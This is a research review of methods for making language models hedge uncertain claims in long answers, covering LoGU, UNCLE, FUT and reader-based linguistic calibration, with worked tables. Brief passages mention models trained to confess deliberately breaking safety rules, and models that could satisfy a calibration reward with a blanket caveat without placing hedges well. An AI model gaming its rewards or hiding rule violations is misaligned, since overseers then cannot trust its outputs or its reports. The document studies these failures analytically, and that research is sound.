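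In their own test, letting contradictions count against later claims had only a small effect, raising the average AUROC from 0.849 to 0.856 on biographies and from 0.733 to 0.738 on LongFact. The full method scored 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on LongFact, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for simply counting supporting versions.

These scores cannot have come from exactly the formula in the paper. That formula multiplies a claim's support by a weight that rises with contradiction, so it would give an uncertainty of zero to a claim that no version supports.

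SALT provides stronger evidence that early errors cause later ones. In the DNA task, the model replaces each letter with a fixed partner, so the correct next letter does not depend on anything it has already written. Amit and colleagues changed earlier letters in a model's answer and had the model generate the next one again. Introducing errors made the next letter less likely to be correct, and correcting existing errors made it more likely to be correct, though the effect was smaller. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten letters.

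They also found that when 15% of the preceding units were wrong, only about half of the following ones were correct. The real effect is probably smaller, because SALT matches units by position and a single skipped letter can misalign all the later ones.

In a biography, doubts about separate claims can therefore have a common source. If Ellvand was really a geologist, the claims about mosses and the field guide are probably wrong too. If the answer hedged only "botanist", those other claims would still look certain.

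### Signals inside the model

Token probabilities take little extra computation because the model already produces them, but they mix doubt about a fact with doubt about how to phrase it. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, three measures based on the original text's token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 to 0.55 on LongFact. One of the three was designed to separate factual doubt from choice of wording. Counting how many versions supported a claim gave 0.83 on biographies and 0.72 on LongFact.

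A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, to predict whether a statement is right. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites research that found activation patterns corresponding to "I know this entity" and "I don't know this entity". If a probe works, the activations contained information about whether the statement was right while the model was writing it.

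*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies probes to long answers as a model writes them. Each token gets the label of the entity it belongs to, and a linear probe learns to predict that label from the model's activations. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, and they outperformed probes trained only on short answers when tested on long text.

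This is the best evidence that a model's internal states contain more information about its errors than its hedges convey. But a probe learns from examples that someone has already checked, so it may partly learn which kinds of detail are likely to be wrong, such as exact dates, rather than whether the model knows a particular date. The model also may not be able to put into words the information that a probe can read.

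### How good could the hedges be?

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that models cannot separate all their errors from what they know. They found that AUROC in earlier studies of factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. For GPT-4o-mini writing biographies, AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.72. Bouchard and colleagues later obtained 0.78 for the same model, so the method matters, but both results are far from 1, which would mean perfect separation.

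Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with confidence scores that were almost perfectly calibrated and separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. If the model withheld its least confident answers until it answered only 5% of all questions wrongly, it would also withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of them. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

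The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Of every 100 questions, it would answer 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, so about 12% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

The same simulation shows how well a model could place hedges. Yona and colleagues drew the confidence of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions. A model that hedged every answer with confidence below a threshold *t* would hedge a share *t*^1.8 of its right answers and 1 − (1 − *t*)^1.3 of its wrong ones. The table applies these formulas to 100 claims, 25 of them wrong.

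| Claims hedged | Wrong claims hedged | Hedge precision | Hedge recall | Error rate among unhedged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 82% | 7% | 24% |
| 10 | 6.1 | 61% | 24% | 21% |
| 25 | 11.7 | 47% | 47% | 18% |
| 50 | 18.0 | 36% | 72% | 14% |
| 60 | 19.9 | 33% | 80% | 13% |

The more claims a model hedged using this signal, the smaller the share of its hedges that would fall on errors. If it hedged as many claims as were wrong, it would mark just under half of the errors. The precision in the first row depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that right answers almost never have very low confidence. The middle rows are less sensitive to that assumption. With bell-shaped distributions and the same AUROC, 25 hedges would still mark about 45% of the errors.

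If the AUROC within a single answer were only 0.6, which SALT's results make plausible, 25 hedges would mark about a third of the errors, compared with a quarter if they were placed at random.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues conclude that a model should usually hedge a doubtful answer rather than withhold it. They compare such a model to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. Its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, so withholding the group loses the right answers along with the errors. Hedging keeps all the answers and warns the reader that each one may be wrong.

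They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a hedged error no longer counts as one. By this definition alone, a model could eliminate hallucinations by hedging everything. They also require faithfulness, which rules that out, but to meet this requirement a model still has to learn to express its confidence in words.

They also answer three objections. One is that work on hedging could divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that developers already have strong reasons to expand models' knowledge, and that hedges are for the errors that remain.

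Another is that users prefer decisive answers. They accept that constant hedging would be a nuisance in creative work, which they exclude from their proposal. They suggest that in long texts a model could flag a single date or line of code without getting in the user's way. They apply the argument to long answers only here, and they do not test it.

The strongest objection is that models may represent truth internally in a way that better probes could detect. Yona and colleagues reply that this would require a representation that works for the whole range of obscure facts, and they point to studies in which probes transferred poorly to new material. The objection gets some support from the probes' AUROC of 0.87 on long text, which clearly beat semantic entropy on the same model but is still well short of 0.95.

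### How much does each explanation cover?

When prompted about each claim, models can express some of the uncertainty that their long answers leave out. The models in UNCLE hedged more facts when asked about each one separately. Bouchard and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each claim. The stated confidence separated right claims from wrong ones better than the method based on separate questions, but less well than the count of supporting versions.

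Training discourages models from expressing doubt by default. Yona and colleagues note that the authoritative text that models first learn from seldom expresses doubt. Later training on human preferences tends to make answers more decisive, partly because users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which models were well calibrated before this later training and overconfident after it. These studies mostly concern short answers and calibration, so they don't directly show that the later training removes hedges from biographies.

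The same training may also weaken the signal. According to Yona and colleagues, it makes models concentrate on their most likely answers. Repeated answers then vary less, so counting how many support a claim is less useful for spotting doubtful ones. Bakman and colleagues observed a related effect when they instructed models to be confident and avoid hesitation. Several uncertainty estimates became worse at finding errors, especially those based on token probabilities in GPT-4o-mini. Estimates based on repeated answers were less affected.

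Other errors leave little trace in the model that it could express. Self-consistent errors like the Svalbard claim are the clearest case. Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules but not factual errors. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had no internal record of their factual errors.

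If 25 of 100 claims are wrong, a model with the recall seen in UNCLE would hedge one or two of the 25. In the simulation, it could mark about twelve by placing 25 hedges as well as an AUROC of 0.71 allows. About ten errors would then go unhedged because the model didn't express its doubt, and the other thirteen because it lacked a good enough signal. If the AUROC within an answer is closer to 0.6, unexpressed doubt would explain only about seven. These estimates combine different models and different definitions of a doubtful claim, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

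## Can training on rewritten claims put hedges in the right places?

Training can make a model express more of its uncertainty in its answers, and it places hedges better than instructing the model to hedge does. But the main method tested on long answers also teaches models to leave out claims, including correct ones.

In LoGU, Yang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small open models from 2023 and 2024, on their own answers after rewriting wrong claims as hedges. The method has two training stages, each meant to correct a different failure. Uncertainty suppression is stating a doubtful claim flatly, as the first Ellvand biography does with the year 1902. Uncertainty misalignment is hedging something the model could have answered correctly, such as where Ellvand studied.

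### Turning wrong claims into hedges

The first stage works like this:

1. The model answers a request such as "Tell me a bio of" a named person.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into atomic claims and checks them by FActScore's method.
3. GPT-4o rewrites some of the refuted claims as hedges that withhold the detail. A claim that someone was born on August 15, 1974 becomes "I am not sure when" the person was born.
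4. GPT-4o joins the hedges and the supported claims into a fluent text.
5. The model trains on the request with the new text as the answer. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers.

Too many hedges would make an answer hard to read, so Yang and colleagues set a target share of hedges, α. If *h* hedges join the supported claims, their share is *h* / (|supported| + *h*). Setting this equal to α gives *h* = α/(1 − α) × |supported|. There may not be that many refuted claims to rewrite, so the number of hedges is

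min(α/(1 − α) × |supported|, |refuted|)

The main experiments use α = 0.2, which allows one hedge for every four supported claims. The Ellvand biography has seven supported claims and three refuted ones. A quarter of seven is 1.75, so about two of the refuted claims become hedges. GPT-4o leaves out the third, because the new text contains only the supported claims and the hedges. If the claim about the expeditions isn't randomly selected, the model trains on a biography that doesn't mention Svalbard.

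When an answer contains many refuted claims, the rule drops most of them. Mistral's original biographies averaged 17.7 supported and 27.9 refuted claims. In a biography with those counts, the rule turns about 4.4 refuted claims into hedges and drops the other 23.5. An average LongFact answer had 28.4 supported claims and only 4.55 refuted ones, so the rule can turn all the refuted claims into hedges. The biographies therefore mainly trained the model to leave claims out, but the training as a whole did not, because LongFact supplied three-quarters of the examples for this stage.

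Yang and colleagues also tried higher values of α on Mistral, using only this first stage. At α = 0.8, an average biography would keep every refuted claim as a hedge. Training on many more hedges did not teach the model to place them better. Hedge precision was 73.7%, down from 77.1% at α = 0.2, and factual accuracy on biographies was 47.0%, down from 54.5%.

The rewritten answers also contain misplaced hedges. One sample about the philosopher Leibniz states that he developed calculus independently of Newton, then questions whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus". It also says that it is unclear whether he contributed to physics and diplomacy, although he worked as a diplomat and did important work in mechanics. The checker probably failed to find support for these claims. A model trained on this text learns to hedge true statements, even about a famous person.

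Some of the suggested wordings also turn the hedge from a statement of the model's own uncertainty into a claim about what is known. The rewriting prompt lists "There is no information about" and "It is unclear" alongside "I am not sure". In LoGU's sample answer about the fictional king Aegon, the trained Mistral wrote that the identity of his parents "remains uncertain". Martin's fictional history names both parents, so the model replaced one wrong claim with another.

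### Training against misplaced hedges

The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each request, Yang and colleagues rank the rewritten answer above the original and the original above a deliberately bad version. The bad version keeps the errors and turns correct claims into hedged ones. The same rule sets the number of hedges, but with the correct and incorrect claims swapped.

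For Ellvand, a quarter of three refuted claims is 0.75, so about one correct claim becomes a hedge. The bad version might say that her profession is uncertain, that she was born in 1902 and led two expeditions to Svalbard, and that her guide appeared in 1951. Under the paper's definition, this version omits the other six correct claims.

For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))])

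Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave the same answer after the first stage. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

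The good and bad versions differ in much more than their hedges. The good version contains the correct claims and no known errors, while the bad version contains all the errors and few or no correct claims. A model could learn to prefer the good version by avoiding content that tends to be wrong, without learning which claims to hedge. Training would teach hedge placement more cleanly if both versions made the same claims and differed only in where the hedges are.

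In both stages, Yang and colleagues trained only a small set of weights added to the model's attention layers. They wanted to change how the model expresses its knowledge without changing what it knows, and they cite research that locates factual knowledge mainly in other layers.

### Better placement, fewer claims

The table shows hedge precision in percent, with the share of wrong claims before training for comparison. The training questions came from the same three collections as the first three tests. ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions, was not used in training, so it is the best check of whether the effect generalizes.

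| Model and questions | Wrong claims, no instruction | Instruction only | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 61.2 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, LongFact | 13.8 | 29.9 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| Mistral 7B, WildHallu | 28.5 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B, ASQA | 28.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 48.1 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
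| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 14.5 | 30.4 | 44.8 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildHallu | 25.6 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASQA | 22.1 | 51.7 | 48.8 | 55.2 |

Training with both stages placed hedges better than the plain instruction did in every row. With only the instruction, the odds that a hedge was justified were 2.0 to 3.8 times the odds that an average claim was wrong. After both stages, they were 2.6 to 7.5 times as high, though the error rate is only a rough stand-in for chance. Fine-tuning alone did not reliably improve placement, and for Llama it did slightly worse than the instruction on WildHallu and ASQA. The preference stage, which is meant to correct misaligned hedges, raised precision in all eight cases.

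The number of claims per answer shows what the models gave up. Yang and colleagues publish all three counts for Mistral.

| Mistral 7B, claims per answer | Correct | Wrong | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 17.7 | 27.9 | 0 |
| Biographies, after fine-tuning | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.82 |
| Biographies, after both stages | 12.3 | 6.54 | 6.32 |
| LongFact, original | 28.4 | 4.55 | 0 |
| LongFact, after both stages | 21.8 | 2.09 | 5.35 |
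| WildHallu, original | 20.8 | 8.31 | 0 |
| WildHallu, after both stages | 18.9 | 3.49 | 4.50 |

In the biographies, the number of errors fell by far more than the number of hedges rose, and the model lost about one correct claim for every four errors it avoided. The trade-off was worse on LongFact, where the model lost 6.6 correct claims and avoided 2.5 errors.

Llama lost more correct claims. Its factual accuracy and error counts imply that they fell from about 22 to 12 per biography and from about 44 to 25 per LongFact answer. It lost fewer than two per answer on WildHallu and none on ASQA. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that their training preserves the total amount of information is fair for the length of most of Mistral's answers, but hedges took up some of the space that correct claims had filled.

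Simply telling a model to hedge can remove even more correct claims than training does. On LongFact, the instruction left Mistral with half of its correct claims, while training kept about three-quarters of them with almost as few errors. On ASQA, the instruction cut Mistral's correct claims from about 10 to 5, while training left it with more than 8. A user who wants few errors would lose fewer correct claims with the trained model.

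Two further comparisons in LoGU suggest that omission accounts for most of the gain in factual accuracy. In one, Yang and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and used only preference training. They report that the models did not express uncertainty effectively, yet factual accuracy on biographies reached 68.7% for Mistral and 74.8% for Llama, each about three points higher than after the full training.

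In the other comparison, GPT-4 rewrote the 10% of Mistral's claims with the highest semantic entropy as hedges and left the rest unchanged. On biographies, 83.1% of these hedges were justified, slightly more than after LoGU's training. But factual accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 41.7%, because most of the errors remained, while the trained model reached 65.4% with a similar number of hedges per biography. On LongFact, 54.6% of the trained model's hedges were justified, compared with 36.3% of those based on semantic entropy. On WildHallu, the figures were 61.8% and 53.1%.

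### Hedges on dates

Training also made the hedges in biographies more specific. After both stages, 26% of Mistral's justified hedges and 39% of Llama's were about dates, and the general hedges about personal life had almost disappeared.

This shift could mean that the models learned which dates they did not know, or learned only that dates are often wrong. In a test that bears on this question, Yang and colleagues trained Llama on answers that Mistral had written, so the hedges marked Mistral's errors instead of Llama's.

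| Llama 3 8B, hedge precision | Instruction only | Trained on Mistral's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 65.4% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| LongFact | 30.4% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| WildHallu | 45.8% | 50.6% | 52.8% |

After the preference stage, Llama's own answers worked better than Mistral's on all three collections. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that this stage has to reflect the particular model's knowledge gaps. But Mistral's answers still produced between half and four-fifths of the improvement over the instruction, so much of what Llama learned did not depend on its own errors. The two models may lack many of the same facts, or both may have picked up general patterns, such as that exact dates are risky. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

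After fine-tuning alone, precision on biographies and LongFact depended little on which model wrote the answers, but Mistral's answers gave the better result on WildHallu. Examples from any model seem to be enough to teach hedging.

### The same training on a fixed list of facts

In LoGU, a model can improve its factual accuracy by avoiding difficult facts. UNCLE prevents this by fixing the content of each paragraph. Yang and colleagues used it to compare three kinds of training for the same two models:

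- Short-answer training uses trivia questions. The model answers each question ten times. If any answer is wrong, it learns to prefer a sentence saying that the question is beyond its knowledge. If all ten are right, it learns to prefer the answer.
- Long-answer training uses LoGU's method.
- Mixed training takes 30% of its examples from the short answers and 70% from the long ones.

Each kind has the same two stages, fine-tuning on about 40,000 examples and preference training on about 20,000. None of the examples comes from UNCLE. The table shows the scores for paragraphs, in percent.

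| Model and training | Hedge recall (UUR) | Hedge precision (UA) | Known facts stated correctly (KCR) | Expression accuracy (EA) | Factual accuracy (FA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction only | 1.12 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, short answers | 13.4 | 48.4 | 73.7 | 50.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 34.2 | 56.1 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, long answers | 40.7 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 51.5 |
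| Mistral 7B, instruction only | 2.16 | 46.7 | 78.9 | 46.9 | 52.7 |
| Mistral 7B, short answers | 10.8 | 51.9 | 79.5 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Mistral 7B, mixed | 43.1 | 54.6 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral 7B, long answers | 37.8 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 52.0 | 53.3 |

Long-answer training raised Llama's recall from about 1% to 41%, compared with 12.5% for the best prompt. The hedges were also placed better than at random, because 60% of them fell on facts unknown to the model, and only 38% of all the facts were unknown. A prompt with ten hedged examples had slightly higher precision, 64%, but produced far fewer hedges. So training made the model hedge much more often than the best prompt did, but it didn't make each hedge more reliable.

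The scores are enough to reconstruct what happened to an average set of 1,000 facts in Llama's paragraphs.

| Fact and statement | Before training | After long-answer training |
|---|---|---|
| Known, stated correctly | 503 | 355 |
| Known, hedged | 6 | 106 |
| Known, wrong or missing | 107 | 155 |
| Unknown, stated correctly | 71 | 25 |
| Unknown, hedged | 4 | 156 |
| Unknown, wrong or missing | 309 | 203 |

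After training, the model hedged 152 more of the facts it did not know and correctly stated 148 fewer of the facts it knew. Expression accuracy weights these changes equally, so it rose by only 0.4 points. The trained model hedged 41% of the facts it did not know and 17% of those it knew. By the calculation used for the Ellvand biography, its hedges separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.62, up from 0.50 before training.

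Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the reader. Someone checking a drug interaction might accept losing one correct statement in exchange for a warning about a fact the model doesn't know, but a student who wants an overview might not. Long-answer training also teaches the model to leave out the fact when it hedges. If the model had kept its best guess and added "probably", readers would have lost much less when it hedged on a fact it knew.

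The warnings replaced fewer errors than would be expected from the recall. Wrong or missing facts fell only from 416 to 358, while correct statements fell from 574 to 380. Llama's factual accuracy dropped by more than six points, although the same method had raised it by almost 20 points on LoGU's biographies. A likely reason is that the trained model skipped some of the facts it had to cover. UNCLE counts these omissions as errors, while LoGU's count of wrong claims leaves them out. The published scores combine missing and wrong facts, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

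Long-answer training raised Mistral's expression accuracy by five points and hardly changed its factual accuracy, a better tradeoff than Llama's. Mixed training gave both models their highest expression accuracy and factual accuracy in paragraphs. It left Llama with more correct statements and fewer errors than long-answer training did, but somewhat lower recall.

### Why short answers teach little about paragraphs

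Training on short answers raised Llama's recall in short answers from 2% to 39%, while the model still correctly stated 80% of the facts it knew. In paragraphs, its recall reached only 13% and its expression accuracy did not improve.

Mistral's transfer may be weaker than the table suggests, because its 10.8% recall in paragraphs does not fit its other scores. Its expression accuracy implies a recall of about 2%, using the base rate of unknown facts derived from its other paragraph scores. The paper's comparison of the same facts in both formats also indicates that Mistral hedged only 0.6% of the facts in its paragraphs. For Llama, that comparison suggests far more hedging in paragraphs than the main scores do, so the exact size of the transfer is uncertain.

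The wording of the short examples may be part of the reason. A model can answer a trivia question by saying that it is beyond its knowledge, but that sentence can't replace one fact in a paragraph that covers six. Short-answer training also uses a strict test of knowledge, in which one wrong answer in ten is enough to make the model decline. If a model gets a fact right 80% of the time, it would fail this test about nine times in ten, but UNCLE would almost always class the fact as known.

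Long-answer training carried over to short answers much better. Llama hedged 71% of its unknown facts when asked about them separately, and Mistral 58%. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on several uncertain facts at once prepares a model for the easier case of one fact. But in short answers, Llama correctly stated only 61% of the facts it knew, down from 89%. Its scores imply that, even after training on long texts, it hedged about half of its short answers but only a quarter of the facts in its paragraphs.

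### Hedging by the model's own confidence

LoGU trains a model to hedge where a fact-checker finds an error. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train a model to hedge where its own answers vary. Their method, faithful uncertainty tuning (FUT), needs no reference answers.

For each training question, the model gives ten answers. A second model scores the intrinsic confidence in each answer by comparing it with the other nine, and a fixed table converts the score into words. Confidence above 0.9 becomes "certain", 0.55 to 0.7 "likely", 0.4 to 0.55 "possible" and 0.2 to 0.3 "unlikely". The table is based on studies of how people interpret such words. Another model then rewrites the sentence to include the hedge, or the program adds a phrase such as "It is possible" at the end. The original model trains on all ten hedged answers,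 so that it learns to hedge its less common answers as well as its most common one.

The two methods would teach different things about the four Ellvand claims from the earlier example.

| Claim | True? | Confidence | LoGU's training text | FUT's training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | yes | 1.00 | states it | "certain" |
| She led two expeditions | no | 1.00 | hedges or drops it | "certain" |
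| She studied in Copenhagen | yes | 0.55 | states it | "possible" |
| Her guide appeared in 1951 | no | 0.45 | hedges or drops it | "possible" |

LoGU's text trains the model to hedge the claim about the expeditions, although the model has no sign of uncertainty to act on. The model may memorize this case or learn a broader rule, such as hedging all expeditions, but neither would help it detect a confident mistake about someone else. FUT avoids this problem, but the model then labels the false expeditions "certain", which makes the mistake sound more reliable than a plain statement would.

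Eikema and colleagues argue that a model should learn its facts in earlier training or look them up, and that its hedges should then convey what it believes. They think training on correctness adds new knowledge about the task and may discard the model's original beliefs. Like Yona and colleagues, they accept that confident mistakes will remain.

They trained three open models on 5,654 questions from PopQA and tested them on 932 others. The table shows faithfulness as cMFG.

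| Model | Plain prompt | Instruction to hedge | FUT, hedge within the sentence | FUT, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Uninformative wording can score as high as 0.75, so Tülu's scores alone are weak evidence that its wording follows its confidence. For OLMo 2 13B, the paper also lists how often the model used each hedge. Shuffling those hedges at random among the answers, and counting each as the middle of its confidence range, would give a score of about 0.63. The actual score of 0.78 is well above that, so the model's wording does follow its confidence. The result also held on two question sets from outside the training data, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77.

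Eikema and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly. For OLMo 2 13B, it fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the test and the type of hedge. A reply counted as accurate if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, even if the model called that answer impossible. Unlike LoGU's hedges, their hedges keep the answer in the sentence, so a reader still sees the model's best guess.

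That case may be common, because the model used very strong words for low confidence. On PopQA, 34% of OLMo 2 13B's answers with the hedge inside the sentence used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible". One reply to a question about who directed a film says a named man is "unlikely" to have directed it. The wording matches the model's low confidence in that name, but it tells the reader only who probably didn't direct the film. "I don't know, but my best guess is" would convey the same doubt and answer the question.

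Eikema and colleagues tested only short answers, nearly all of which made a single claim. They skipped splitting answers into claims and left long texts to future work. A version for biographies would need a way to handle details that the model's other biographies omit, or it would train the model to call those details "certain". For long answers, *LoVeC* (2026) and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead train models to give each claim a numerical confidence, with factual correctness as the target.

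## Can rewards or later editing attach the right confidence to each claim?

LoGU's hedges mark a claim as doubtful but don't show how doubtful it is. Other methods aim to show degrees of confidence, so that a claim with a 30% chance of being right reads differently from one with a 70% chance. Some reward the model during training for stating suitable confidence, and others edit the answer after the model has written it.

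Rewards and later editing can both bring stated confidence closer to accuracy on average. There is much less evidence that they lower confidence in the claims within an answer that are more likely to be wrong, because most tests cover only one question per answer or pool claims from many answers.

### Calibration through a reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge confidence statements by their effect on a reader's forecasts. In their example, a doctor reads a clinical note written by a model and later has to decide what condition the patient has. She uses the note to assign probabilities, such as 80% to one condition and 20% to another. The model is linguistically calibrated for her if the forecasts she forms are calibrated. The definition depends on the reader because two people may take "fairly sure" to mean different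 probabilities.

Training can then use a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the right answer is known. If a reader of text *z* faces question *x*, whose correct answer is *y*, the model's reward is

reward = log *f*(*x*, *z*)ᵧ

where *f*(*x*, *z*)ᵧ is the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. This rule is strictly proper, which means that the expected reward is highest only when the forecast matches the true probabilities.

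The Ellvand biography shows why such a rule favours targeted hedges over a blanket caveat. Suppose a reader estimates how likely each of the ten claims is to be true, using the confidences in the first section's table. A forecast of zero for something true would score minus infinity, so Band and colleagues set a minimum probability of 0.0001.

| Version of the biography | Forecast for each claim | Average log score |
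|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 1 for all | −2.76 |
| Blanket caveat | 0.7 for all | −0.61 |
| Three hedges, two of them on wrong claims | 1/3 if hedged, 6/7 if not | −0.48 |
| Three hedges, all of them on right claims | 1/3 if hedged, 6/7 if not | −0.98 |

Targeted hedges score best, followed by the caveat and then misplaced hedges. But most of the improvement over the unhedged version comes from lowering confidence everywhere, so a model can earn most of the available reward before it learns where to put hedges.

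### Training with a simulated reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, after Claude 2 had turned each question into a broader request. One request asked for a paragraph about the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship.

The first training step, summary distillation, teaches the model to state its confidence. For each of 10,000 requests, the base model writes eight paragraphs, and Claude 2 merges them into one. The merged paragraph uses phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of" and "I am certain that", and expresses more confidence in a claim if more of the eight paragraphs make it. Its stated confidence therefore reflects the number of paragraphs that support each claim, which is one of the better claim-level estimators. The model then trains on the merged paragraphs.

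The second step is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for the answers it writes. The model writes a paragraph for each of another 40,000 questions, and a simulated reader forecasts the answer from that paragraph. The reader consists of two small models that imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. Answers that the paragraph doesn't mention get a probability of zero.

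Because the reader's probabilities may not add up to 1, the reward includes a penalty:

reward = log(probability of the correct answer) − 5 × |1 − sum of all probabilities|

The formula here omits a constant and a second penalty that keeps the model close to its state after the first step. Band and colleagues prove that the expected reward is still highest when the forecast equals the true probabilities. But the formula treats different kinds of hedge very differently, as three sentences about Ellvand's year of birth show.

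| Sentence | Reward if she was born in 1902 | Reward if she was born in 1905 |
|---|---|---|
| "She was born in 1902." | 0 | −9.2 |
| "I estimate a 30% chance that she was born in 1902." | −4.7 | −12.7 |
| "She was born in 1902 (50%), 1904 (30%) or 1905 (20%)." | −0.7 | −1.6 |

If the reader takes the percentage literally and finds no other answer, the single hedged date earns a lower reward than the flat statement, whether or not the date is right. The model gains by hedging only if it spreads its confidence over several candidates. When a question has a few likely answers, that tells a reader more than "I am not sure" would. But a list of candidates would be tedious for a year of birth that could be any of thirty, and an honest hedge on a single year goes unrewarded.

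### Results with simulated and human readers

Band and colleagues measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the readers' top forecasts into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. The main comparison model was trained with reinforcement learning for factual accuracy on the same questions, but not to state its confidence. The table shows results with Claude as the reader.

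| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | Science exams: accuracy | Science exams: ECE | Biomedical questions: accuracy | Biomedical questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 63.3% | 0.37 | 56.1% | 0.44 | 38.0% | 0.62 |
| Eight merged examples in the prompt | 61.4% | 0.26 | 54.8% | 0.32 | 38.2% | 0.48 |
| After summary distillation | 61.0% | 0.17 | 54.9% | 0.31 | 38.5% | 0.39 |
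| After reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 0.11 | 56.9% | 0.21 | 38.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4, asked to state its uncertainty | 77.7% | 0.21 | 68.5% | 0.30 | 62.3% | 0.36 |

Comparing against the first row overstates the improvement, because Band and colleagues gave every answer from the accuracy-trained model a confidence of 1, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. The second row is a better comparison because that model also states confidence. Compared with that model, the full training cut the ECE on TriviaQA by more than half without any loss of accuracy.

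The gains shrank on unfamiliar subjects. On the biomedical questions, accuracy was 39% and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.34, as it would be if the answers sounded about 73% certain on average.

GPT-4's results are consistent with UNCLE's finding that models rarely hedge when told to. When asked to give probabilities for its TriviaQA answers, GPT-4 had an expected calibration error of 0.21, barely better than the 0.22 it would have scored by stating every answer with full certainty.

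Crowd workers then replaced the simulated reader for 1,008 TriviaQA questions. They read paragraphs from three models and reported how much confidence each paragraph gave them in its leading answer, and whether that answer was correct. They were told to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE with human readers | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
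| Trained for accuracy | 59.6% | 0.40 | 0.37–0.43 |
| After summary distillation | 57.4% | 0.16 | 0.14–0.19 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.12 | 0.09–0.15 |

The human results are close to the simulated ones, which is reassuring because the training used no human forecasts. But the researchers selected workers in a way that favoured agreement. Of 117 candidates, 15 passed two qualifying rounds on unambiguous examples, and the researchers later removed five whose answers no longer matched Claude's. Many of the confidence statements were also plain percentages, which are easy to copy. The test shows that careful readers can recover the model's stated confidence from a paragraph, but not how people would read "I believe" when nobody has told them to look for signs of confidence.

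### Does a calibrated reader prove that the hedges are well placed?

A reader can make calibrated forecasts from text whose hedges don't distinguish between claims. Band and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a model can get a perfect ECE by giving every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. They therefore plotted accuracy against confidence, and found that the trained model used a wide range of confidences and was more accurate on TriviaQA when its confidence was higher.

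This rules out the same caveat for every answer, but a model could still apply a single caveat to everything in an answer. The test includes only one question about each paragraph, the one the request was based on. For the paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel, the score depends only on how much probability the reader gives to *Treasure Island*. The paragraph may also describe the hero's home, the author and the fate of the treasure, but no question tests those claims. A model that began with "I am 65% sure of everything in this paragraph" could score as well as one that attached 65% to the title and a suitable figure to each other claim. The training reward has the same limitation.

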